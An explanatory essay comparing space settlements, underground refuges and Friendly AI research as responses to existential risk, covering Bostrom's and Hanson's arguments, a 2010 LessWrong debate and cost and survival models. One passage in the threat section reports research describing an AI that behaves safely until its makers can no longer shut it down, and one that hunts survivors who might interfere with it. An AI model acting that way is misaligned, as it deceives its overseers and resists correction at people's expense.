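# Space colonies, underground shelters and Friendly AI research as responses to existential risk

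## The three responses and the threats they are meant to meet

Donors, governments and researchers choosing a career can try to make human extinction less likely in at least three ways, which compete for limited money and working time. The first is to build a settlement on Mars, the Moon or elsewhere off the Earth, which might survive if everyone on Earth died. The second is to build a protected refuge on Earth, such as a deep bunker or a converted submarine. The third is to research how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe, which was called Friendly AI research in the 2000s. These projects do not all guard against the same disasters, so the choice depends heavily on which disaster one expects.

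The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its central term in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also count. A global catastrophe is a broader category that covers any disaster that does great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers.

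Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why extinction is so much worse than a disaster that kills most people. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the bigger gap between peace and the 99% war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the second also removes everybody who would have lived later. Bostrom estimates that there could be at least 10¹⁶ such lives, assuming a billion people at a time over the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable. The argument assumes that a possible future life counts as much as a present one, which Bostrom adopts as a simplification and does not try to prove. This assumption is especially important for refuges, because a bunker for a hundred people is a poor way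 to save lives if only those hundred count.

### Four threats

Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone, because people live scattered across the planet, some out of contact for months and some with years of food in store. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) therefore sorts threats by how they would reach the last survivors. A threat may be everywhere at once, like a poison throughout the atmosphere, or people may carry it with them, as they carry an infection. It may ruin the environment that survivors need, or strip society of an ability it cannot do without. Someone or something may also seek out the survivors.

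Nuclear war would kill in two stages. Blast, fire and fallout would come first, and the launch could take minutes. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) cites a 1979 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that an all-out war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians within 30 days, which is far short of extinction. The second stage is nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that would follow if burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere. It would last for years and reach countries that no missile had hit. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an older introduction by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that a winter severe enough to kill everyone is very unlikely according to climate models, though the models are uncertain and even a mild winter could cause mass starvation. People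 who survived the strikes would face cold, hunger and the loss of the institutions that might have fed them.

Engineered disease could spread further, because people would pass it to one another. The influenza of 1918–19 killed a little over 3% of the world's population. Bostrom worried about a designed virus that combined high mortality with long latency, so that carriers would feel well and travel widely before borders closed. As evidence that a highly lethal virus can be made by accident, he cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and instead produced a mousepox strain that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. A small team could do this kind of work in an ordinary-looking laboratory, which makes it far harder to police than a weapons programme that needs plutonium. The deaths might occur over months, or over years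 if the incubation period were long. But a virus spreads only where its hosts go, so to kill everyone it would have to reach submarines, shelters and peoples who avoid outsiders. If it failed to reach them all, whoever released it might try again.

Molecular nanotechnology means proposed machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Some designs would copy themselves, and the feared scenario, known as grey goo, is that bacterium-sized copiers consume the living world. Bostrom thought deliberate release was a larger danger than an accident, since careful engineers could leave out self-copying or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. An attacker could ignore these precautions, and Bostrom expected a destructive copier to be easier to build than a worldwide defence against it. He also took seriously an argument that states with this technology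 would face strong pressure to arm quickly and strike first. The speed of a release would depend on how fast the machines copied themselves, and because their numbers would grow by doubling, the spread would look slow until near the end. Like a virus, the copiers would spread indiscriminately, but they would not need a human host to reach a place. A state could also use the same tools to build weapons that it could aim. 80,000 Hours regarded atomic manufacturing as considerably less imminent than engineered pandemics or dangerous AI.

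A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligent machine that, without malice, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that people need energy and materials to stay alive, and that a powerful AI may have other uses for those resources. It also gives two reasons to expect little warning. First, an AI that could not reach its goals if its makers shut it down has reason to act safe until they can no longer stop it. Second, an AI able to do AI research could improve itself faster than researchers and governments could respond, although the paper concedes that diminishing returns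 would slow this improvement.

AI is the only one of the four threats that might itself plan to pursue its victims. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Such a system could work out in advance where people planned to hide. Even without hating them, it would have a reason to pursue survivors, because they might one day get in its way. In the 2010 resource scenario, the AI doesn't hunt people, who die as a by-product. The difference may not matter much to people in a bunker if the AI also has a use for the rock around them.

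### Prevention and survival

A bunker does nothing to stop a war. Prevention keeps the disaster from happening; survival measures accept that it may happen and try to bring some people through. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put a further layer between the two, response, which means stopping a disaster that has started before it becomes global, as when doctors contain an outbreak. They then write the chance of extinction from a given threat as a product,

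p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe at all, g the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe goes on to kill everyone. Take invented figures of 10%, 50% and 2%. The product is 0.1%, and halving any one of the three factors brings it down to 0.05%. So the useful question for a funder is which factor the money can halve most often. The size of the drop in percentage points misleads: taking c from 10% to 5% does exactly as much good here as taking e from 2% to 1%.

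Factors close to 100% are usually hard to halve. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause global damage, so the authors advise against spending on keeping the damage local. The same reasoning applies to AI. Beckstead holds that a runaway AI would have little trouble destroying any survivors, which puts e near 100% for that threat. Anyone who agrees with him will want to spend on reducing c. For a pandemic or a nuclear winter, where e already looks small, a well-designed and affordable refuge might halve it.

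Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading money over all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. They limit this advice to large budgets, since a small one may be spent before returns on the best option begin to fall. They also do not address how to divide money between different threats, which is much of what someone choosing among a Mars colony, a bunker and an AI laboratory has to decide.

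Space settlements and refuges are both meant to help people survive a disaster. A settlement on another planet is meant for disasters that affect the whole Earth, while an isolated shelter is meant for infections and, if it can produce its own food, ruined harvests. Their greatest strength is that nobody has to predict the disaster correctly. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded, includes "unknown unknowns" among the things a refuge might help people survive.

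Friendly AI research is mainly preventive, since its first purpose is to stop an AI disaster from starting. Its early supporters claimed more for it. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to give advice on policy and to shorten the dangerous gap between the first destructive nanomachines and a working defence. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined a Friendly AI that would work eagerly on protection against nanotechnology and refuse to develop nanotechnological weapons. Yudkowsky and colleagues added the eradication of diseases and an end to long-term nuclear risk. If they are right, one line of research lowers c for all four threats, which no bunker could do. But somebody has to build the AI, and it has to be safe and arrive before the disaster it is meant to prevent, whereas a bunker is of some use as soon as it opens.

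### Self-sustaining and long-lasting refuges

Beckstead uses "refuge" for a place designed so that its occupants are especially likely to survive a global catastrophe and can help with the recovery. An ordinary cellar that happens to escape the worst damage does not count. The definition does not specify how long a refuge must keep people alive, and proposals differ so much on this that it helps to have two names.

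A long-lasting refuge relies on stored supplies and durable equipment for years or decades, until the danger has passed or the survivors can undo the damage. Most existing shelters fall well short. According to Beckstead, Switzerland's communal bunkers hold food for four and a half months, and an American nuclear submarine can stay under water for more than 90 days. One private builder advertised shelters for stays of six months to five years. The Future of Humanity Institute sketched a more ambitious refuge deep underground, which would be defensible and have supplies for a decade or more. Its permanent staff would live in quarantine and come out with the tools for subsistence farming. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, propose using military nuclear submarines or vessels derived from them, which could supply their crews with energy, oxygen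 and fresh water for years, and perhaps with food.

A self-sustaining refuge can survive and grow indefinitely without outside supplies. It has to grow its own food and eventually make its own replacement parts and the machines that make them. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, list isolation and self-sufficiency among the qualities of a successful refuge. Sites off the Earth are exceptionally isolated, but Baum and colleagues warn that they can be very expensive, though builders might reduce the cost by adding a refuge to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway.

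Whether a refuge can rely on stores or must be self-sustaining depends on whether the disaster ends. Soot settles out of the air, and an epidemic may stop when it runs out of hosts, so stored food can keep people alive until then. If the Earth's surface stayed deadly, stores would only postpone the deaths. A Mars base that still depends on cargo from Earth could last only until its spare parts ran out, so it is a long-lasting refuge rather than a self-sustaining colony. It is also an awkward refuge, because its people would have to cross space again to rebuild anything on Earth.

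### From Friendly AI to alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, defined "Friendly AI" as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make and carry out plans in the real world. The definition covered systems far beyond human ability. It also ruled out any safety method that relied on the AI staying unintelligent or believing falsehoods, because Yudkowsky thought such methods would fail in the long term.

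By 2010 the emphasis had moved to motives. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote of benevolent motivations that stay stable while the AI rewrites itself. They compared this to Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people. An AI with good goals should likewise protect them, so the task was to find a design that had good goals from the start rather than add a conscience to an AI built without them. They did not think programmers could simply write the goals down, because human values are too complicated and change over time. An AI with the fixed values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*,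 observe that this leaves open how much agreement is enough. They also report that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

According to a forum discussion, *when was the term ai alignment coined*, the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda between 23 October and 20 November 2014. One participant remembered the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting the word "aligned", but another had asked Russell, who denied coining it.

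The work itself has also changed. Yudkowsky in 2001 was designing a goal system on paper, while alignment researchers today mostly study neural networks, which get their abilities from training. AI safety research includes any work to prevent harm from advanced AI, and alignment is the part concerned with the AI's own goals. Alignment is also a weaker requirement than Friendliness. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be humanity, one person or one institution. An AI aligned with a military general staff could help to fight a nuclear war, whereas a Friendly AI in the 2001 sense was supposed to refuse. The hope that safe AI would also prevent the other three disasters comes from the older, more demanding idea, and alignment in the narrower sense would not be enough to fulfil it.

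## The 2010 LessWrong debate on rockets, bunkers and Friendly AI

In 2010 a dispute about NASA's budget led contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where many supporters of Yudkowsky's institute wrote, to argue over all three responses in a single thread. The Obama administration had asked for $3.3 billion over three years to help private companies develop cheap craft for carrying astronauts. A congressional committee proposed $1.3 billion, and many in Congress were angry about the jobs their states stood to lose if NASA changed direction. The contributor who started the thread thought the dispute was lowering humanity's chances of survival.

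Many people on the forum had by then lost interest in space. They reasoned that a colony founded before advanced AI would add nothing, because a misaligned AI would kill the colonists along with everyone else, and a Friendly AI could build far better spacecraft than any space agency. The post did not dispute this, but argued that a colony could help people survive engineered diseases or nanotechnological weapons, which might come before advanced AI.

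### Growth first

The economist Robin Hanson replied that the ability to launch things into space does not reduce existential risk. He argued that only a space economy that could survive without Earth would reduce it, and that in 2010 such an economy was so far off that cheaper rockets barely brought it closer. He thought it far better to grow the world economy and its technology first, and to work on cheap space flight once an independent settlement was nearly feasible.

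The post's author answered that a base on the Moon or Mars would not have to make everything it used, because a reactor, a thick dome and large stores of food and chemicals can last a long time. The people inside could wait out a nuclear winter or spend decades looking for a cure for an engineered virus. They might even develop defensive nanomachines to fight grey goo, though the author admitted that this would be much harder. Such a base would be long-lasting rather than self-sustaining. But a mine in Canada can also hold a reactor and several decades of food, so this concession removes much of the reason for leaving the Earth.

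*An informal review of space exploration*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a position close to Hanson's. It argues that humanity could forget about space for 200 years at little risk from natural cosmic hazards and then settle it far more easily with better technology. It also doubts that the decades-long search for a cure would succeed, because a few staff on a space station would be unlikely to find one if billions of people and all the best hospitals on Earth had failed to before the disease killed them. That seems right for a station with a handful of doctors, although they would have more time than the hospitals did.

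The same review raises a problem for Hanson's argument. Economic and technical growth makes it more likely that somebody builds a hostile superintelligence, and progress in biotechnology creates new sources of plague. Growth therefore brings forward both the colony and the disasters it is meant to protect people from. Hanson's argument works well against buying rockets early, but it doesn't establish that faster growth makes people safer, which would depend on whether defences improve faster than weapons.

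### A race between two dates

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the forum, thought that Friendly AI research and protected shelters on Earth were "vastly more efficient" than colonising space. A colony would add protection only if it could restart civilisation after a disaster that also destroyed the shelters, which he considered unrealistically difficult in the near future. He expected that by the time a colony could do this, most dangers other than AI would have either passed or happened, and that people could strengthen shelters sooner and for less money.

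Another participant saw that this claim depends on two probability distributions, one for the time until a working colony exists and one for the time until a non-AI catastrophe, and asked Nesov to post his. Call the two times T_C and T_D. The colony is of use only if T_C comes first, and if the two are independent, the chance that it does so in time for a disaster is

P(T_C < T_D) = Σ P(T_D = t) × P(T_C < t),

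summed over the periods t in which the disaster might fall. The figures below are invented. They put the chance of a disaster within 90 years at 20%, with half of that chance in the first 30 years, and they suppose that a colony has a 10% chance of opening by year 30 and a 40% chance by year 60.

| Years from now | Chance the disaster falls here | Chance the colony is already open | Chance of both |
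|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 30–60 | 6% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 60–90 | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| Total | 20% | | 2.2% |

Even a colony that never failed once open would protect against only 2.2 of the 20 percentage points of risk, or about a ninth. A bunker that was certain to open by year 30 would be ready for 10 points. If it failed in three disasters out of four, it would still protect against 2.5 points, slightly more than the colony.

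If the order of the danger is reversed, so that 4 points fall in the first period, 6 in the second and 10 in the third, the colony is ready for 4.6 points and the bunker for 16. A bunker that failed three times in four would be worth 4, a little less than the colony. So Nesov's conclusion depends on the danger coming early or the shelters being fairly good, and it's strongest if both hold. People who expect the worst weapons to arrive late in the century and to reach into bunkers have a reason to disagree with him.

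The arrival of advanced AI is a third relevant date, because both sides agreed that a colony would add little after it. If AI comes in year 60, the last row of the table no longer applies, and the colony is left with 0.6 points against the bunker's 6. Expecting AI sooner therefore weakens the case for a colony, even for someone who worries more about plague than about AI. *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a companion thread on the same forum, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting superintelligence "in one to ten decades and probably on the lower side of that". Its author found this unsupported. Carl Shulman, who wrote the 2010 paper on AI risk with Yudkowsky, replied there that the time left until 2100 was 1.5 times as long as the history of AI research, and that computing hardware and brain imaging were improving quickly.

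### The sealed research institute

Nesov then argued that if a Friendly AI could repair the world, the survivors would not need to, so no refuge had to be capable of reseeding civilisation. A Friendly AI research institute would be enough, either in space or in a shelter on Earth, if it let in no physical matter from outside and could last until the work was finished.

The refuge therefore needs supplies only for the length of a research project, and it can hold fewer people than a minimum viable population, since the AI would help with what came afterwards. Unlike every other refuge in the debate, the institute would also be useful if no disaster happened, because its staff would be doing the preventive work anyway.

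A shelter does need the right people inside when the door closes. Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, a written debate between a supporter of space colonies and a supporter of shelters on Earth, proposed a closed settlement that would double as a government-sponsored technology hub. Cheap housing would attract software engineers, who would rotate in and out in quiet times and be locked in when danger rose. A commenter, John Schilling, objected that the plan probably wouldn't work if people came and went freely until the day of the disaster. He is surely right in the case of a virus that spreads for months before anyone feels ill. A real quarantine would mean asking scarce researchers to live apart from the world for years, and some of the best would decline.

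Those who accepted would have to stay well enough to think clearly. Nick D and Rob S describe Biosphere 2, a sealed structure in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. Over 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9% to 14.5% of the air because bacteria in the rich soil were consuming it. At the lowest levels, the crew reported that they could no longer do basic arithmetic. Staff outside pumped in more oxygen. A sealed institute would have no outside help, and the same fault would have ended its research well before it killed anyone. Stored oxygen might avoid the problem for a few years, but the longer the research took, the more the institute would depend on recycling.

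Computing hardware looks like a worse obstacle. Shulman's argument that AI might come soon relied partly on cheap hardware, which lets researchers run many experiments and gives them a reason to invent methods that need a lot of computation. An institute cut off from chip factories would have only the machines it had when it was sealed, would lose some each year as parts failed, and would have to generate its own power. This may have seemed a minor problem in 2010, when Friendly AI work was mostly theory, but alignment research on large neural networks is much harder to do in a bunker.

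The institute would have no competitors if the disaster killed everyone outside the shelter. But if it killed a third of the world's population, the surviving laboratories would probably still have more staff and computers than the institute, which couldn't stop them from building a misaligned AI first. The institute therefore matters most in a fairly narrow range of disasters, bad enough to halt AI research everywhere else for decades but not bad enough to breach the shelter. Dwindling food would also give its staff a reason to switch on a system before they were sure it was safe.

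If they succeed, whether their AI could undo the disaster depends on what the disaster was and what tools the AI had. Soot from a nuclear war would have settled by itself. An AI might well design a treatment for a virus, and a small laboratory could perhaps make enough for the few people who needed it. Against self-copying machines that had already consumed the surface, the AI would have only the contents of one building, and a plan for defensive nanotechnology is of little use without equipment to make the first device. The idea is therefore more plausible for plague than for grey goo. It is also more plausible if Friendly AI is nearly finished when the disaster strikes, but in that case more money for the ordinary laboratory might have let it finish beforehand.

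### What it costs to leave the Earth

The post's author conceded that building in space would cost more than building on Earth. The Space Shuttle cost about $1.5 billion a flight and carried 25 tons to low orbit, or $60,000 per kilogram. For SpaceX's Falcon 9 the author calculated $5,000 per kilogram, and for its planned heavy version about $2,500. Every kilogram of a colony has to be launched, so the extra cost of building in space rises in proportion to the launch price. The author guessed that this extra cost would stop mattering at around $200 per kilogram, below which a nuclear-proof shelter with a very reliable quarantine would cost about as much to build on Earth as a habitat would in space.

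Launching a 10,000-tonne base (an invented figure) into orbit would cost $600 billion by Shuttle, $25 billion at $2,500 per kilogram and $2 billion at $200 per kilogram. Getting it from orbit to the surface of Mars would add to the cost. The author also mentioned a proposed gun that would fire bulk materials into space for $250 per kilogram. At that price, a thousand tonnes would cost a little over 1% of NASA's yearly budget. The $200 threshold came with no calculation, and it covers only launch costs, which have no bearing on how easily a colony could be repaired.

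Nick D and Rob S tried to compare the costs of complete projects. They took Elon Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a self-sustaining Martian city of a million people and scaled it down to 16,000, which gave $1.6–160 billion for transport alone. For the shelter, they started from the world's largest office building, which cost about $1 billion in today's money and has room for 4,000 families. Both figures are too low. A town of 16,000 would need many of the same industries as a city of a million, so its cost would not fall in proportion to its population. Their shelter figure of $250,000 per family is the price of the office building divided by 4,000, with nothing added for growing food or making air. The shelter would probably still be cheaper, because a Martian town would need the same closed systems and would have to ship them.

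### What it costs to persuade people

The most unusual argument in the 2010 post was that campaigners should compare options by the protection gained per hour of campaigning, not per dollar spent, because their hours are limited. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dollar spent on bunkers buys ten times as much safety as a dollar spent on space, but an hour of advocacy raises a hundred times as much money for space as for bunkers. An hour spent campaigning for space would then produce ten times as much safety as an hour spent campaigning for bunkers.

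The author expected such a gap because space programmes bring jobs and appeal to national pride and the wish to explore, while a shelter for a few thousand people looks like an elite saving itself. The author concluded that people worried about extinction should praise space exploration whenever it came up, say nothing about bunkers, and get on with Friendly AI research. Pointing out publicly that bunkers were more efficient might weaken support for space exploration without getting any bunkers built.

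American history offers a fairly direct test. On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress in one speech for both a Moon landing and a nationwide programme of fallout shelters, as Astronomy's *May 25, 1961* (2026) recounts. Time reported that he wanted to triple civil defence funding, from $104 million to more than $312 million. NASA compares the Moon programme in scope with the Panama Canal and the Manhattan Project. Shelters did badly, with an estimated 200,000 in 1965, or one for every 266 households, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014).

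The rockets won without consistent majority support from the public. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think the Apollo programme was worth its cost. The one exception was a poll at the time of the first landing in July 1969, when only 53% approved of the expense. Launius attributes the decision to the Cold War, in which space flight stood in for military confrontation. A later study of his, summarised by Cowing (2018) in *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*, found that a small base of supporters had done more for the agency than the general public had, so a campaigner for rockets in 1965 would have been wrong to focus on ordinary voters.

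Shelters did arouse resentment. Owners talked of shooting neighbours who tried to get in, and one man in a Chicago suburb told a reporter he would mount a machine gun at the hatch. Kennedy came to wish he had never raised the subject. Still, Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the movement's collapse mainly to lack of interest, and indifference is easier to overcome than hostility. A House subcommittee that had refused since 1955 to hold hearings on shelters finally agreed, and according to Time, eight weeks of testimony from 108 witnesses changed its attitude. Even after that much advocacy, the bill to subsidise shelters in schools and hospitals stalled when President Johnson did not press for it.

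These programmes were meant to protect tens of millions of people for a couple of weeks. Eisenhower had turned down a national system partly because estimates of its cost ran from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a National Park Service history. A refuge against extinction could be thousands of times smaller, and governments have built small shelters without persuading the public. The bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia was ready in 1962 and stayed secret until 1992. It is a poor model in one respect, because it was exactly the kind of shelter for the powerful that people were supposed to resent. But it shows that a single bunker can face little political opposition if few people have to agree to it.

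Nick D and Rob S add that a space colony, once built, is harder to shut down than a shelter on Earth. A government can close a shelter in a single year of budget cuts, whereas bringing colonists home would take several years and billions of dollars. This point persuaded the supporter of Earth shelters to concede the whole debate, just as the supporter of space was conceding that shelters should come first. The argument assumes that nobody would abandon colonists by cancelling their cargo. That is probably true while the public is paying attention, but a colony that depends on cargo from Earth is not yet much of a refuge.

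### What the money would otherwise buy

A smaller quarrel in the thread was over what asteroid defence should be compared with. One participant put the chance of an impact by an object more than a kilometre across at about 1 in 5,000 per century, and called this small next to the risks from biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. Nesov concluded that resources should move to the larger risks. Someone replied that money taken from asteroid defence would go back into the general budget instead, and that most of what governments and consumers buy has nothing to do with extinction. Somebody gave lipstick as an example of a vastly worse investment than asteroid defence.

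A third commenter pointed out that the two sides were answering different questions. Someone controlling the whole national budget should follow Nesov and compare asteroid defence with every other way to reduce risk, but a voter in a referendum on asteroid defence alone should compare it with whatever the government would otherwise do with the money. The original poster reasoned like the voter, assuming that NASA's billions would never fund Friendly AI and were therefore worth steering towards something slightly useful.

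Polls from the 1960s support this view of where the money would have gone. According to Launius, most Americans preferred to spend money on cleaner air and water, job training and poverty relief, and HuffPost cites a 1965 Harris poll in which 57% preferred to spend the space money on desalinating seawater. None of these is ordinarily considered a defence against extinction, but they can still help prevent it. *An informal review of space exploration* argues that even a slight loss of wealth or peacefulness on Earth could be more dangerous than having no protection from asteroids, because a nuclear war is much more likely than a large impact.

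Shulman said in the thread that underground refuges and space compete for the attention of people who care about existential risk, even if not for the same money. He suggested that anyone wanting to use NASA's budget should push for more experiments like Biosphere 2, officially as preparation for space travel. This is cleverer than praising rockets, since a closed habitat that works in Arizona is useful both for a bunker and for Mars. One objection was that such projects are not isolated or long-lasting enough to protect anyone. That is true of the experiments themselves, but their builders would still learn from them.

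### The challenge to the Singularity Institute

*Other Existential Risks* asked whether a private donor, who is free to give to any cause, should choose Friendly AI. Its author understood the Singularity Institute to claim that work on AI was the best way for an organisation like itself to prevent an existential catastrophe, and that a gift to the institute reduced the risk more cheaply than any other gift. Such claims need a numerical comparison with work on other dangers, and the author knew of none that the institute had published. The author allowed that AI might deserve first place, but thought that nobody had the evidence to say so with confidence. In 2014 the author added a note that the institute had changed substantially and that the criticisms no longer applied.

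Nesov argued that humanity must eventually get Friendly AI right to survive in the long run, so it might as well concentrate on that now, even if AI was not the nearest danger. The author took this seriously but objected that effort spent on AI would not be available to stop a disaster that might come first. This objection turns the timing argument against Nesov, since Friendly AI, like a colony, could arrive too late.

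Others argued that AI deserved money because it was neglected. The author answered that a problem may be neglected because nothing can be done about it. Shulman explained the neglect differently. Governments prepare for engineered diseases because lesser outbreaks kill people, and they work to prevent nuclear war because of the casualties they expect, with or without a nuclear winter. Protection against the extinction-level versions is partly a by-product of these efforts. In 2010 hardly anyone feared a lesser version of the AI risk, although Shulman saw the beginnings of such fear in the concern over military drones. On this account, an extra dollar for AI did more good because so little had already been spent. This is a claim about marginal value, so it could be true even if AI were not the largest risk.

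One participant asked about putting people and supplies deep underground. Another answered that this would help against an asteroid but not against subtler, more likely threats, and that the money would be better spent on sky surveys, which might find the asteroid in time to deflect it. The questioner replied that such a plan works only if people can anticipate every significant threat.

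## Hanson's hundred-person refuge and Beckstead's test

Three years before he told LessWrong debaters that cheap rockets could wait, Hanson proposed a way to survive disasters that nobody anticipates. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson 2007) describes secret rooms deep in a mine, with ample supplies and some means of watching the surface, from which a small group might emerge to start again. The essay was published as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). Beckstead later examined the proposal and doubted that such a refuge would often determine whether humanity recovered. The two disagree mostly about whether a disaster could leave so few survivors that another hundred people would matter.

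### Counting the survivors

Records of past disasters often follow a simple pattern, which Hanson takes as his starting point. The chance that an event is worse than some threshold falls as a power of that threshold:

P(S > s) = k s^(−α).

Here S is the severity of the event, s is the threshold, k is a constant for how common such events are, and α is the "power", which determines how quickly events become rarer as severity increases. For deaths in war, Hanson uses a power of 0.41. A war ten times as deadly is then only 2.6 times as rare (10^0.41 ≈ 2.6), so the few largest wars account for most of the expected deaths. The same holds for any power below one. Earthquake deaths also have a power of 0.41 and hurricane deaths 0.58, whereas floods, tornadoes and terrorist attacks have powers of about 1.4, which makes their extremes too rare to worry about much. Hanson gives 0.26 for plagues, but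 this figure comes from measles and whooping cough, which are weak evidence about an engineered virus.

No recorded disaster has come close to killing everyone, so Hanson has to guess what happens at the far end of the curve. He tries two rules for turning severity into deaths. Let T be the number of people alive before the disaster and D the number who die. The first rule, a hard cutoff, is

D = min(T, S).

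Deaths equal severity until nobody is left. Both the 2007 draft and the chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book print max(T, S) instead. This must be a mistake, since it would mean that even the smallest war killed the entire population. The second rule, a soft cutoff, is

1/D = 1/S + 1/T.

| Severity, as a multiple of the world's population | Share killed, hard cutoff | Share killed, soft cutoff |
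|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% |
| 66 million | 100% | all but about 100 people |

Under the soft rule the number left alive, L = T − D, works out at T²/(S + T). The last row of the table follows from this, taking the world's population in 2007 as 6.6 billion. Putting the result into the original power law gives a second one, which counts survivors rather than deaths and holds when they are few:

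P(L < s) ≈ k′ s^α, where k′ = k T^(−2α).

The hard cutoff assumes that survival depends almost entirely on the strength of the disaster and that people differ little in their ability to withstand it. On this assumption, Hanson puts the chance of a disaster that kills everyone at roughly 1 in 1,000 per year. For between one and a hundred people to survive, the severity would have to fall within a hundred deaths of the whole population, and the formula gives odds of about 1 in 160 billion per year. A refuge meant to save a tiny surviving group from extinction would therefore almost never be of use, so Hanson concludes that people could only try to prevent large disasters.

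The soft cutoff assumes that people differ a great deal in where they live, what they have stored, their health or their military strength. On that assumption, Hanson puts the annual chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people at about 1 in 500,000, and the chance of one that leaves nobody at less than 1 in 3 million. At least five-sixths of the danger therefore comes from disasters that leave some survivors but fewer than 100, and a refuge could save humanity in those cases. Over a century, the risk of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people is about 1 in 5,000, the same figure that a participant in the 2010 thread gave for a large asteroid impact.

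These numbers are slightly inconsistent. If 1 in 1,000 is right for the hard cutoff, the soft formula gives about 1 in 1.6 million for fewer than 100 survivors, a third of Hanson's figure. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty about the shape of the curve, which nobody has observed at this extreme. Hanson calls the analysis very crude.

Using the hard cutoff to dismiss refuges is also somewhat circular, because a bunker makes some people much harder to kill than others. If everyone is equally vulnerable today only because nobody has built a good shelter, the first good shelter would soften the cutoff. So the hard cutoff rules out refuges only for threats that would get through any shelter, and we can't use the formula to identify those threats.

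### How few people are enough

The minimum viable population in the model is 100 people living close to one another. Hanson calls this figure somewhat arbitrary, but bases it on genetic studies suggesting that groups of about seventy people colonised both Polynesia and the Americas. These studies may overstate small groups' chances of survival, because groups that died out left no descendants to test. Hanson also mentions that the human species began with perhaps 10,000 members, which some researchers consider the minimum for a functioning sexual species. If they are right, the yearly risk in the soft model rises by a factor of 100^0.41, or about 6.6, to roughly 1 in 76,000.

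By contrast, halving the minimum multiplies the risk by 2^(−0.41), or about 0.75, which is the 25% reduction Hanson reports. Doubling the number of people who live through the collapse after a disaster would do the same.

His next calculation is wrong. He suggests that a sperm bank, or some sturdier technology for storing and implanting genes, might cut the minimum from 1,000 people to 10, and says that in his example this equals a fiftyfold reduction in the rate of disasters. His formula gives a reduction of 100^0.41, or about 6.6-fold. His 25% figure gives the same result, since going from 1,000 to 10 takes between six and seven halvings, which together leave about 15% of the risk. A fiftyfold reduction would need a power of about 0.85, twice the one he uses for wars. The published chapter repeats the error. The error matters less than its size suggests for deciding whether to store genes,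 because a 6.6-fold cut already removes 85% of the modelled risk and a fiftyfold cut would remove 98%.

Distance may be a bigger problem than genetics. Hanson warns that if the survivors were scattered across the Earth and could not reach one another, humanity might need many thousands of them. If they were spread evenly over all the land on Earth, it would take about 114,000 survivors to put a hundred in an area the size of England. In the soft model, the chance of falling below 114,000 is about 1 in 28,000 per year, eighteen times the chance of falling below 100. Real survivors would live in clusters, so this overstates the danger, but it suggests that a refuge would be valuable largely because its occupants were already in one place.

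### Hunter-gatherers in the mine

In Hanson's example, only one in fifty of the people who survive the disaster also survive the social collapse that follows. He admits this ratio is speculative but gives reasons to expect heavy losses. Modern production needs electricity, water, transport, medicine and much else at the same time, and a long failure in any one can make the rest fail. People also become less trustworthy, because they mostly keep their word for fear that others will remember if they don't, and a judge whose life is in danger may take a bribe anyway. Thieves then expect to go free, and nobody wants to plant or build what someone else will steal. A refuge would therefore have to survive desperate neighbours as well as the disaster, which is why Hanson wanted it isolated, well defended or secret.

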